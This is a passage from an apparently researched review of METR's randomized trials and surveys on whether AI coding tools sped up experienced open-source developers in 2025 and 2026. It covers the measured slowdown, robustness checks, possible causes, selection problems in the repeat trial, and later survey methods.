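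When the trial ended, 27 tasks had not been through review. The main analysis gave them the average post-review time for their condition. To test extreme alternatives, the researchers assumed an hour of further work on all such tasks in one condition and none in the other, then reversed this. A slowdown remained both times, even though an hour is at least four times the usual post-review time.

Three other regressions gave similar results. One left out the forecasts, another used the forecast of the time with AI, and the third allowed each developer a different general speed.

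Unfinished tasks are a greater threat to this kind of trial. If developers give up on hard tasks when they can't use AI, the tasks they complete without it will be easier, and AI will look slow by comparison. The developers had promised to finish every task, but this was not their full-time job. Three of them left a total of seven no-AI tasks unfinished, and four left a total of six AI-allowed tasks unfinished. Excluding the three developers with unfinished no-AI tasks raises the estimated slowdown to 42%, while excluding everyone with an unfinished task of either kind gives the 21% in the table. Such a large change from removing a few developers shows how little data there is in each subset.

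Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks. Eleven were too hard, five no longer mattered, and someone else had already done three. The developers said that the rule on AI played no part in these decisions, and the researchers found nothing to contradict this when they read through the tasks. This is reassuring, but developers who dropped tasks because they couldn't use AI would be likely to call them too hard, and the check depends largely on the developers' word.

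The agreement among these analyses makes it unlikely that the slowdown depends on one choice of method, but it is not a replication, because they all use the same 16 people. The analyses also don't establish whether the slowdown came from the tools, the projects or the experiment itself, and critics have offered several explanations.

### What developers and experts expected

Before assignment, the developers forecast that tasks would take an average of about 111 minutes without AI and 85 minutes with it, or 24% less time. After the trial, METR asked each developer for a single estimate of how AI had affected their speed overall, where 2 meant twice as fast, 1 meant no change, and 0.5 meant half as fast. Weighted by the number of tasks each developer completed, the estimates implied that AI had reduced completion time by 20%.

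METR also collected forecasts from 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts while the trial was running. The economists were mainly academics and doctoral students from leading programs, and the machine-learning group included employees of leading AI companies. Both groups received a description of the trial and a list of the projects. The table shows each group's average forecast as a speed factor.

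| | Change in time with AI | Speed factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84 |

The experts had some reason to think carefully, because METR offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate forecast and the rest up to $100. Under the $50 formula, someone who predicted a speed factor of 1.64 would have earned about $18, compared with $49 for predicting no effect. The briefing mistakenly gave the share of developers with Cursor experience as 25% instead of 44%, but this should have led the experts to expect a smaller benefit from AI, so it does not explain their optimism.

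Developers who recorded their own times could still badly misjudge how AI affected them, because they never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. To detect the slowdown, they would have had to compare different tasks and adjust for their difficulty, as the regression does.

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. They also seem to have known, to some extent, which tasks suited AI better, though they overestimated the benefit on all of them. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast savings of at least a third, and the slowdown was larger where they had forecast smaller savings. A survey could therefore be useful for identifying where a tool helps most, even if the respondents' estimates of the total benefit are badly wrong.

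METR (2025) considers the gap between the developers' beliefs and the measured effect better established than the slowdown. On the logarithmic scale, the measured effect is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, but about five from the 20% saving that developers reported afterwards (treating that figure as exact). A somewhat different group of tasks might well have shown no slowdown, but it seems much less likely that chance alone hid a saving as large as the developers believed in.

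For this reason, METR considered building its main chart around the phrase "Developers Overestimate Speedup." It also expected the gap to hold in more settings than the 19% figure. But it put the slowdown in the title because it was confident in the measurement and thought a milder title would understate the finding. The slowdown was also in some tension with METR's earlier research, which had found rapid growth in the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete. If METR's general view was wrong, playing down the less convenient result would have made it easier for METR to keep overestimating AI.

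In *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, Becker told the podcast host McKenzie that people should not put much faith in researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work. Such reports are one proposed way to measure the acceleration of AI research.

Becker avoided saying that people are always too optimistic, because the experiment was small. The freelancers in Peng and colleagues' study had underestimated how much Copilot helped them. If errors can go in either direction, a company can't correct its survey results by subtracting a fixed amount.

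### What the study does not show

Becker and colleagues warned against overgeneralizing from the result. They do not claim that these developers or projects are typical, so the trial does not show that AI fails to speed up most software developers. Their evidence suggested that the slowdown was partly due to the developers' close knowledge of the code and the projects' size and age. They considered the result consistent with large gains on small new projects, or for people working on unfamiliar code. The trial provides no evidence about work other than software development.

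The study also doesn't rule out that these developers could have gained from the AI models of early 2025. Cursor normally generated only a few thousand tokens (short pieces of text) per request. Letting the model make many attempts and select the best, giving it better instructions, or training it further on a particular project might have produced a speedup, as might much longer experience with the tools. AI may also have sped up some developers and tasks despite the average slowdown. When the effect was estimated separately for each developer, a quarter were faster with AI, though these estimates are very imprecise.

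The researchers thought that more reliable or faster models could soon help developers even in this setting. Their preliminary tests suggested that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution to tasks in several of the same projects, though they usually left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules.

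## Why the developers were slower, and how far the result reaches

METR's developers could choose not to use AI even on the tasks that allowed it. If they had noticed it slowing them down, they could have stopped using it and lost little time. An explanation of the slowdown therefore has to cover both why the tools slowed the developers down and why they kept using them.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, using the screen recordings, surveys, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They judged that five probably contributed and six probably did not, and they could not determine whether the other ten did.

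| Judgment | Possible causes |
| --- | --- |
| Likely | Over-optimism about AI; developers' familiarity with their projects; the projects' size and complexity; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked |
| Unclear | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; unusual tasks; AI widening the scope of tasks; the order of tasks; which developers took part; trading speed for ease; poorer first drafts; lack of skill with AI; waiting for AI output; failure to get the best out of the models |
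| Unlikely | An unfamiliar code editor; breaking the rules or not using AI; unfinished tasks; errors in measuring time; the choice of statistical method; outdated models |

They describe this evidence as speculative because 246 tasks are too few to test so many explanations. Even if none of the 21 mattered, testing each independently would give about a two-in-three chance that at least one looked statistically significant. The table therefore shows informed judgments, and nobody knows how much of the 19% slowdown each cause explains.

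### Where the time went

The recordings provide the most direct evidence of why the developers were slower. Annotators labeled each stretch of work as one of 27 activities, such as reading code, running tests or waiting for AI output. The researchers then excluded recordings if the developer broke the rules, long stretches were faulty, or the length differed greatly from the reported time. This left 84 hours of video from 74 tasks, 44 of which allowed AI.

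With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts, and had no activity on the screen for a somewhat larger share of the time.

Reviewing and waiting can't account for the whole slowdown. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. Reviewing and waiting take up 13% of the 119 minutes, or about 15 minutes, which leaves four of the 19 extra minutes unexplained. Prompting, idle time and slower progress elsewhere must have added those four minutes, and more if AI saved any time on coding.

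Some of the idle time may have come from distraction. One developer told METR that he went on Twitter while the AI worked. Another recalled often opening other websites while a prompt ran and staying on them long after it finished, though less often during the trial.

These percentages come mostly from shorter tasks. Labeling was slow, so Becker and colleagues had annotators start with the shortest recordings to get through as many as possible. The 74 tasks averaged 68 minutes of video, while tasks in the trial as a whole took about two hours. Many developers also didn't record small changes they made after a review. If AI wasted more time on long tasks, these percentages would understate the waste.

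### The likely causes

According to Cursor's records, the 13 developers who used METR's subscriptions accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. A tool with a low acceptance rate can still save time, because a developer may need only a few seconds to reject a bad suggestion. At 44%, the tool saves time overall if an accepted suggestion saves more than about 1.3 times as much time as a rejected one wastes.

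Developers could lose a lot of time on AI code they ended up rejecting. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all the changes and writing the code himself. They also spent time on the AI code they kept. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI code they used, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

Developers had to do some of this cleanup because the AI didn't follow their projects' conventions. The maintainer of jsdom asked Cursor's agent to write many similar tests, but it ignored the patterns in neighboring files. For example, it left out the link to the bug that each test was meant to cover. He wouldn't have minded on a small new project, but he thought consistency mattered in a million lines of code, so he had to keep checking the agent's work and revising his instructions.

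Other requirements weren't written down anywhere. One developer said a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older data. The model didn't have this information, and he found such knowledge very hard to put into a prompt. Developers also reported that AI performed badly on large files and large changes, and sometimes edited unrelated parts of the code.

The evidence on familiarity is somewhat stronger, because it includes a comparison within the trial. Before random assignment, developers rated their experience with each type of task and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them more on tasks where they had more experience and on tasks they could do from memory. But METR collected these ratings for only about half the tasks, and Becker and colleagues call the evidence moderate.

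Developers' comments fit this pattern. One thought AI had saved him three hours when he was first using Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes. Another said an agent could not do better than the dedicated maintainer of a specialized part of the code.

These causes are difficult to separate because someone who has maintained a large project for years usually knows it well and remembers many decisions that nobody wrote down. The trial can show that AI did badly under this combination of conditions, but not which condition mattered most.

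Developers may have kept using AI because they wrongly believed it was saving them time. Ease may have been another reason, since some developers found the work less tiring with AI, and 69% continued to use Cursor after the trial. The jsdom maintainer enjoyed trying to make the agent do all of a repetitive job, although he doubted that this was faster. If people judge their speed partly by how hard the work feels, a tool that makes work easier could seem faster than it is, but METR did not test this.

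### What the analysis left open or ruled out

Several developers said that being in an experiment sometimes led them to use AI when it wasn't helping. Developers who said they were experimenting with AI, or using it as much as possible, had a larger estimated slowdown than those who said they used it normally, but the estimates were too imprecise to show a clear difference. If the experiment caused overuse, these developers might lose less time to AI in their ordinary work.

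Developers also chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. They might have done the no-AI tasks when they were fresh and the AI tasks when they were tired. Nobody reported doing this, but METR didn't see their whole working week and could not rule it out.

Most of the causes in the "unlikely" row concern measurement and method, and the slowdown remained after checks on them. Outdated models are also an unlikely explanation. In the 44 valid recordings of tasks that allowed AI, developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning in 25%, the ordinary version in 34%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 23%. These were among the best coding models of the time. Developers did most of the work in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude 4 Opus.

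### Practice with the tools

More than half of the developers had never used Cursor before the trial. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, suggested that they were slow because they were still learning to use it. On this view, a trial with experienced users would have found a benefit.

Becker and colleagues looked for signs of learning in three ways. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who had not. Excluding up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks from each developer made little difference. The slowdown also did not clearly shrink over developers' first 50 hours with the tool. A few more days of practice therefore probably would not have removed it.

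In the original data, only one developer had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that developer took about 25% less time with AI. Willison and others saw this as a sign that expertise with the tool helps. After publication, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. With both developers in the group, the estimated effect is roughly zero.

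Two people can't show what long practice does. They differed in their projects, their tasks and probably their general skill, and METR had not randomly assigned their levels of experience. A developer who has relied on AI for years may also have become slower without it. This would make AI look more helpful in a trial even if the developer had not become better at using it.

Nate Rush, one of the trial's two lead authors, replied to Willison that earlier trials had found gains among people who had no more experience with their tools than these developers had. This is a fair point, but participants in several of those trials used autocomplete, which takes less skill than directing an agent. Rush also noted that more than 90% of the developers had experience with prompting. Most outside reviewers who raised experience as an issue before the results were known asked only about prompting. Rush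 accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn and that the trial could not measure their effect.

The participants' accounts are consistent with such skills making a difference. The jsdom maintainer found agent mode easy to learn and doubted that inexperience was a major cause. But he hadn't written standing instructions for the agent, because he didn't expect them to be worth the effort for a few weekends' work. He thought they might be for someone who used agents every day. Another participant, who also hadn't written any, lost time repeatedly correcting the same small mistakes.

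### Sixteen developers

Critics often object that 16 people are too few. This objection combines doubts about whether the trial measured the effect on these developers precisely and whether the result applies to anyone else.

The trial's precision depends largely on its number of tasks, 246, because each developer worked both with and without AI. Given the trial's standard error, an estimated slowdown had to be at least about 17% to be statistically significant, and the estimate of 19% was only just above that. If the true slowdown was, say, 8%, a trial of this size would usually have found nothing significant, and any significant slowdown it did find would have been at least twice the true size. The direction of the result is therefore more credible than the exact figure.

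Individual results are much less precise. METR gave one participant a personal estimate that ranged from 40% less time with AI to 200% more, so that person could not tell from the trial whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

More tasks from the same developers would narrow the main interval but would not show whether other developers are similar. The 16 developers worked on 14 projects. The four most active completed 93 of the 246 tasks, and the least active completed two. Even among maintainers of large open-source projects, a different group might have gained or lost more.

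Developers who rely heavily on AI had a reason not to take part, because they would lose it on about half of their tasks. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they would probably not join another such trial for that reason. Becker and colleagues added this concern when they revised the paper. If heavy users did stay away, and they gain more from AI than others, the trial may overstate the slowdown for maintainers in general.

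### Tasks that developers kept back

Developers also chose which tasks to submit. One participant later described holding back work that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. This person also preferred well-defined tasks and left out large, open-ended new work, where AI might have helped more.

The jsdom maintainer said he normally spent his time on the project reviewing other people's changes, but used the trial to work through a backlog of bugs, missing features and missing tests. In interviews with METR, developers said their tasks were normal for their projects but smaller than average.

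To see how much this selection could matter, suppose AI adds 19% to the time for submitted tasks and halves the time for those held back. There would be no overall slowdown if the held-back tasks made up about 28% of the work (measured by how long it would take without AI), which is a large but not absurd share.

The direction of the bias is also uncertain. Small, clearly described tasks may suit AI better than vague ones, which would make the trial too favorable to AI. But experts may also do these tasks fastest on their own, which would bias the trial the other way. Becker and colleagues could not tell which effect was larger.

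Selection can't easily explain why the developers thought AI had helped. METR's exit survey asked about the tasks in the experiment, so the estimated time saving of 20% and the measured slowdown concern the same tasks that developers had submitted.

### Quality and scope

Extra time might be worthwhile if it produced better or more complete work. AI can make optional improvements seem easy enough to attempt. One developer said that without AI he would probably not have put so much effort into getting his Python tools right. Another made some tedious changes only because AI was available.

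On AI-allowed tasks, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and more code does not necessarily do more. Developers who said that AI had widened the scope of their tasks were slowed down less than the others. If wider scope were the main cause of the slowdown, one would expect them to be slowed down more, although people may not judge their own scope accurately.

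METR read the pull requests and found no obvious difference in quality between the two conditions. All the developers said they submitted only high-quality work to their projects, and the projects' reviewers enforced strict standards. AI-assisted work was therefore unlikely to be much worse, but it could have been better, because two changes can both pass review while one is easier to maintain. Independent graders who did not know which changes involved AI could have tested this, but the trial did not use them.

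### Code that passes tests but is not ready to merge

The slowdown is in tension with earlier METR research, which estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of a set of software tasks that take people an hour. Many tasks in the trial were about that long, so one might expect the same model to save developers a lot of time.

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) tested a possible explanation. Benchmarks usually count code as correct if it passes automated tests, but maintainers also want it to be readable, documented and accompanied by new tests before they merge it into the project. METR gave 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects to an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fifteen came from stdlib, a large JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

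The agent worked alone and could not see the tests the developers had written for their own solutions. Its code passed all of these tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR excluded attempts in which the agent had found the developer's finished solution online. METR staff then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 tasks and judged none ready to merge.

| | Passed the tests | Failed the tests |
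| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts reviewed | 4 | 11 |
| Main function wrong or missing | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |

One task was to write a function that cuts text into pieces without splitting an emoji made up of several characters. The agent's function passed the tests, but it was longer than the developer's, repeated unnecessary checks, and did not use an existing function for part of the work. It also lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

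The estimated repair time averaged 42 minutes across the 15 attempts. For the four that passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the developers had needed to do such tasks from scratch. Automated test results were therefore a misleading measure of how much work remained.

These figures do not fully explain the slowdown, however. If fixing the agent's code took 42 minutes and doing the whole task took 78, starting with the agent should have saved time. METR's reviewers made their rough estimates while looking at the developer's finished solution. Developers in the trial had no such solution, and they also had to write the prompt, wait, read the code and find what was wrong with it. Those steps could take up much of the difference, but METR did not time them.

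The comparison was also small, and its tasks came from projects with unusually strict standards. METR used a simple agent and did not try hard to improve its performance. Above all, METR tested a model from early 2025, so the results don't show how much repair late 2026 models' code needs.

A larger study suggests that the gap between passing tests and being ready to merge extends beyond those two projects. METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects. According to The Decoder, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

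The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers apparently disagree about what is good enough, so some rejections of AI code depend as much on the reviewer as on the code. The August 2025 comparison had no baseline of human-written changes, so its finding that none of the 15 attempts was ready to merge may be somewhat harsh.

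### The claim the trial supports

The trial provides good evidence that, in the first half of 2025, access to AI tools made these 16 developers slower on the tasks they submitted, which came mostly from large projects they knew well. The slowdown may have been much smaller or larger than 19%, but the tools almost certainly did not save the 20% of their time the developers believed they had saved.

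The trial included no beginners and few small or new projects, so it can't support the broader conclusion some readers drew, that AI slows down all but the least competent programmers. AI also slowed the participants less on unfamiliar tasks, and many programmers spend much more of their time on such work than these maintainers did.

Later data did not confirm the slowdown. The estimate for the original developers changed from 19% more time with AI in METR's first trial to 18% less in its second. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, wrongly describes the estimate as "essentially unchanged". The error may come from reading METR's "-18%", which means a time saving, as another slowdown. METR considers the new figure unreliable, mainly because developers who did not want to work without AI stayed away, but their absence probably makes the estimated saving too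 small.

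## August 2025 to February 2026: a repeat trial undermined by developers unwilling to work without AI

Coding agents spread quickly during 2025, so METR needed to know whether experienced developers still took 19% longer with AI, as in its first trial. In August it began a second trial with more developers and newer tools. Tasks took less time with AI, but METR did not trust the estimates. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and some participants held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and explained why the method was failing.

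### More developers, less pay

Ten developers from the first trial returned, and METR recruited 47 new ones. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). The developers were again highly experienced, with a median of ten years, but the new recruits' projects were more varied, and some were smaller and less mature.

The procedure stayed the same, but many developers now used agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

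METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. If tasks averaged two hours, as in the first trial, 800 of them would cost about $80,000 at the new rate and $240,000 at the old one. The first trial's 246 tasks had cost roughly $74,000, so the lower rate let METR run a much larger trial for about the same money. The lower rate also gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

### The estimates

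| | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Speed factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 |

METR writes the two new results as speedups of "-18%" and "-4%", where the minus sign means less time and not a slowdown.

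Both new intervals are consistent with no effect, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The new recruits' smaller estimated time savings are still a little surprising, because some of them worked on smaller and newer projects, and *Vibe Coding* conjectures that AI's gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse on mature code. The estimates point in the opposite direction, but they are too imprecise to be strong evidence against the conjecture, and the two groups may also have differed in who agreed to take part.

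The change from 19% more time to 18% less is harder to attribute to chance, since the gap would be about 2.3 standard errors if the two estimates were independent. But at least six of the original 16 developers did not return, and those who did brought different tasks and earned a third as much as before. The comparison can't separate the effect of better AI, the obvious explanation, from the effects of these other changes.

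Results can also vary a lot between trials. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the first trial, estimated that if AI's effect varied between trials as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, a repeat could find developers taking anywhere from 55% less time with AI to 193% more, even with no progress in AI. This range is probably too wide for a repeat with many of the same people, but it is a good reason not to treat the new recruits' result as a measure of progress since early 2025.

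The estimated time saving also depends on the averaging method. METR's regression compares typical tasks and found that returning developers took 18% less time with AI. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalyzed the same data by comparing total hours, which gives long tasks more weight, and found a 25% reduction. In the first trial, the same change in method had instead raised the estimated slowdown from 19% to 24%. Lijo counted only nine returning developers in the data and drew no further conclusion from them.

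Even without selection bias, a modest effect would have been hard to detect in a trial of this size. Lijo estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change would take about 1,350 tasks, and proportionally more developers, if task times varied as much as in the first trial.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR was mainly concerned about who took part. A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks they chose. One developer from the original group was "torn" between helping to update the evidence and using AI. If the developers who stayed away would have saved more time with AI than those who joined, the trial underestimates how much time AI saves developers in general.

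That is likely, but someone's refusal to work without AI doesn't prove that AI makes them faster. Most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor afterwards, although AI had slowed the group down.

Of the developers who did join, 30% to 50% said in METR's surveys that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

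In an invented example, developers have 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of them and 75% on the other 40. If the developers submit only the 60, the average saving on the submitted tasks is 10%, compared with 36% across all 100.

| | Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submitted | 60 | 600 | 540 | 10% |
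| Withheld | 40 | 400 | 100 | 75% |
| All | 100 | 1,000 | 640 | 36% |

A perfectly run trial would report 10%, which is correct for the submitted tasks. Over all 100 tasks, however, AI saves 36%.

METR thought the selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias. In the example, though, developers withhold only 40 of the 100 tasks, and the trial still misses most of the saving. If they withheld 10, the overall saving would be 16.5%. The survey can't show which case is closer to the truth, because it measured how many developers withheld any tasks, not the share of tasks they withheld.

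The direction of the bias depends on whether the developers were right about the tasks they withheld. If AI would have added 10% to the time for those 40 tasks, the overall saving would be only 2% and the trial would have overestimated it. The first trial's developers were too optimistic about AI in general, but they could partly tell which tasks suited it. AI therefore probably would have saved more time on the withheld tasks than on the submitted ones, though perhaps much less than the developers expected.

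METR attributes most of the increase in selection to higher expectations of AI, based on interviews and surveys, and thinks the lower pay also contributed. Both changed between the two trials, so the data can't show how much each mattered.

### Problems with the recorded times

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. As in the first trial, dropping the hardest no-AI tasks would make AI look less helpful. The developers' forecasts can't correct for difficulties that appeared only after work began.

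Agents also made it harder to say how long a task took. Suppose, as another invented case, that a task would take a developer 40 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends ten minutes giving instructions and checking the code, and works on something else during the 50 minutes that the agent runs. AI has saved 75% of the time if the developer records ten minutes, but added 50% if they record the full hour.

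Reported times understate the time AI saves if they include periods when the developer was busy with another task, and overstate it if they omit interruptions, such as briefly checking on an agent or getting back into the other task. Developers told METR that these times were hard to report, so the error could go in either direction and differ from person to person.

Some developers also reported differences in quality, such as in the number of tests or the amount of documentation. The time saving understates the benefit of AI if developers used it to do a more thorough job, and overstates the benefit if they accepted worse code because an agent had produced it.

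Agents had also led some developers to take on more of the kinds of work that agents are good at, and the trial may have included less of this work than their ordinary weeks did. If so, the estimated time saving would be too low for the work they actually do. But some of that work may have consisted of "Cadillac tasks", on which large time savings are worth little, so the estimate could either understate or overstate the value of AI.

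METR judged these problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks. It considered its estimate a likely lower bound on AI's benefit to these developers, but a poor guide to how large the benefit actually was. The lower bound depends on METR's judgment about which errors are largest, because timing errors and differences in quality could also have made the saving look too big.

### A reanalysis of the public data

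METR published the data, and in March a blogger looked for signs that AI had helped much more on some tasks or with some developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found that tasks took 6% less time with AI over the whole sample. An average of METR's two published estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, is also about 6%, with an interval from roughly 16% less time to 5% more.

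TFD then compared tasks using the forecasts developers had made before learning whether they could use AI. AI reduced completion time by 12% on tasks where developers expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. This fits METR's view that developers withheld tasks with above-average gains, but the difference is modest. The tasks with the largest expected gains may be missing from the data, so those gains can't be estimated from the submitted tasks.

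The comparison has other weaknesses. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation, partly because a high cutoff produced a larger difference. The cutoff also mixes expected benefit with task length, since nobody can expect to save an hour on a 40-minute task. The 12% might therefore reflect something about long tasks in general.

TFD fitted a model with a separate baseline speed and AI effect for each developer. The largest estimated effect was a 25% reduction in time. Models of this kind pull extreme results toward the average, so a few lucky tasks have less influence on the estimates. But 25% is still the highest of dozens of uncertain estimates, and TFD did not calculate their uncertainty.

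TFD also tried to estimate the effect of selection by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest observed gains. Averaging the observed and hypothetical groups gave a time saving of about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favor a large effect and did not present the result as a best guess. The calculation also assumes that the missing cases are no more extreme than the most extreme ones in the data, which selection makes doubtful. If the developer who avoided 20-hour tasks was even roughly right about them, some savings were far above 25%.

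### Neither an 18% gain nor a second slowdown

People soon cited the trial in support of opposite conclusions. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, responded to posts that presented it as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That figure came from ten returning developers, and its confidence interval includes zero. The posts left out the 4% result for the 47 new developers and METR's warning that the data were unreliable.

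The other mistake was to treat the second trial as confirming the slowdown, as *Vibe Coding* did. Its table of productivity claims lists the first trial as "–19% (slowdown)" and the second as -18% for the original developers. The first minus sign means lost speed and the second means saved time, so opposite results look almost identical.

METR repeated its trial with 57 developers but could not get a representative set of people and tasks. Both of the newer estimates point toward AI saving time. The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* (2026) instead reported that METR could not repeat the study because developers refused to take part. The article also suggested that AI may slow developers down, but that result comes from the 2025 trial.

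METR believes, largely from its conversations with participants, that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it describes the trial as only very weak evidence of how much more. In its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, METR makes the stronger claim that the new data suggest recent models "cause material acceleration". The raw estimates and the likely direction of the bias together make that reading plausible, but the intervals alone do not establish it.

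### The rising cost of a comparison without AI

The better AI gets, the more time a developer loses by working without it. If AI saves 10% of the time, a job that takes ten hours with AI takes about 11 without it, and few people would mind the extra hour. If AI saves 75%, the same job takes 40 hours without it. At $50 an hour, METR would then pay $2,000 for the job instead of about $550, and the developer would lose 30 hours that could have gone into other tasks.

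Higher pay would persuade some developers to work without AI, but those who gain most from AI would need the most pay, and they are the people METR most wants to study. METR expected this selection problem to get worse as models improved. It listed six other ways to learn about productivity, each of which avoids part of the problem.

Developers in short, intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, would go without AI for less time, so more of them might join and follow the rules. But they could postpone the tasks best suited to AI until the trial ends, and a few days may be too short to show how people reorganize their work around agents.

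METR could randomize developers instead of tasks. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but heavy AI users would be even less willing to join, and the trial would need a larger sample. Participants may also not follow their assignment. In the Copilot trial at Microsoft, many developers did not take up the tool, but by late 2025 the greater risk was probably that people in the no-AI group would use AI anyway.

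Giving everyone the same task stops developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but it means comparing different people, whose skills vary. Set tasks also don't show how developers use agents on their own work, according to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026). If one group must work without AI, heavy AI users may still decline to take part. METR avoided this problem in a fixed-task pilot later in 2026 by comparing two AI models, as described in its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026).

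*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a proposal from outside METR, goes further and drops the no-AI group. Researchers would estimate how long each task takes without AI and measure only how long it takes someone with the latest model. Fifty tasks averaging an hour with AI would cost around $10,000 for each new model, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research. The results would depend on how accurate the estimates are. One suggested task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter (a program that runs JavaScript code), which might take 80 hours by hand. If a developer with AI finished it in four hours, the speed factor would be 20, but if the true time by hand was 40 hours, it would be only 10.

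METR also planned more evaluations of agents working alone. These need no control group and are easy to repeat with each new model, but they leave out the person who chooses the task, corrects the agent and decides whether the code is good enough. METR also said that by early 2026 the best models could already do nearly all the tasks in its newly expanded test suite.

Records of ordinary work avoid the recruitment problem because developers don't have to change how they work. METR noted that Claude Code authored about 4% of commits on GitHub. METR was also exploring transcripts of developers' sessions with agents. Such records can show how much people use AI and what for, but not what the same people would have achieved without it.

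The last option was to ask developers directly. Despite the first trial's evidence that such answers can be badly wrong, METR was optimistic that carefully chosen questions could be useful when combined with studies of how people spend their time. It published a survey of technical workers in May 2026.

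## Spring and summer 2026: estimating uplift from surveys and code output

By early 2026, many developers would not work without AI even for pay, so METR and others turned to methods that did not require anyone to give it up. They asked workers how much AI helped them and compared how much code engineers produced before and after coding agents became available. These methods are cheap, and AI companies can use them on their own staff.

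Neither surveys nor comparisons of code output randomly assign people to work without AI. Survey respondents have to imagine how their work would have gone without it. Comparing code output in 2026 with output in 2024 counts every other change since then, in staff, projects or priorities, as an effect of AI. A larger sample does not reduce either error.

### What 349 technical workers reported

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had programmed for 12 years but had used coding agents for only seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

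Respondents answered three questions about the value of their work: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. They also estimated speed, as how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI.

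The median value uplift was between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question, and the median speed uplift was 3. For one of the value questions, respondents also estimated past and future uplift. The median was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027.

The figure for March 2025 is close to what the developers in METR's first trial believed at about that time, when AI was slowing them down. The agreement therefore shows that people's impressions are stable, but it is little evidence that they are right.

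METR found its respondents through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed took part. It paid about 70% of participants an average of $200. Heavy users of AI reported larger gains than others, so the medians are too high if those users were more likely to answer. Those users had a reason to avoid METR's second trial that doesn't apply to a survey.

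### Checking the answers

METR gave each response points for signs of carelessness or confusion, such as shares of working time that added up to far more than 100%, longer experience with AI agents than with language models of any kind, or speed and value answers that pointed in opposite directions. It removed the 10 responses with the most points, out of 359. About a third of respondents had no points. A stricter or looser cutoff would have made little difference to most of the main results, but the median for speed would have changed more.

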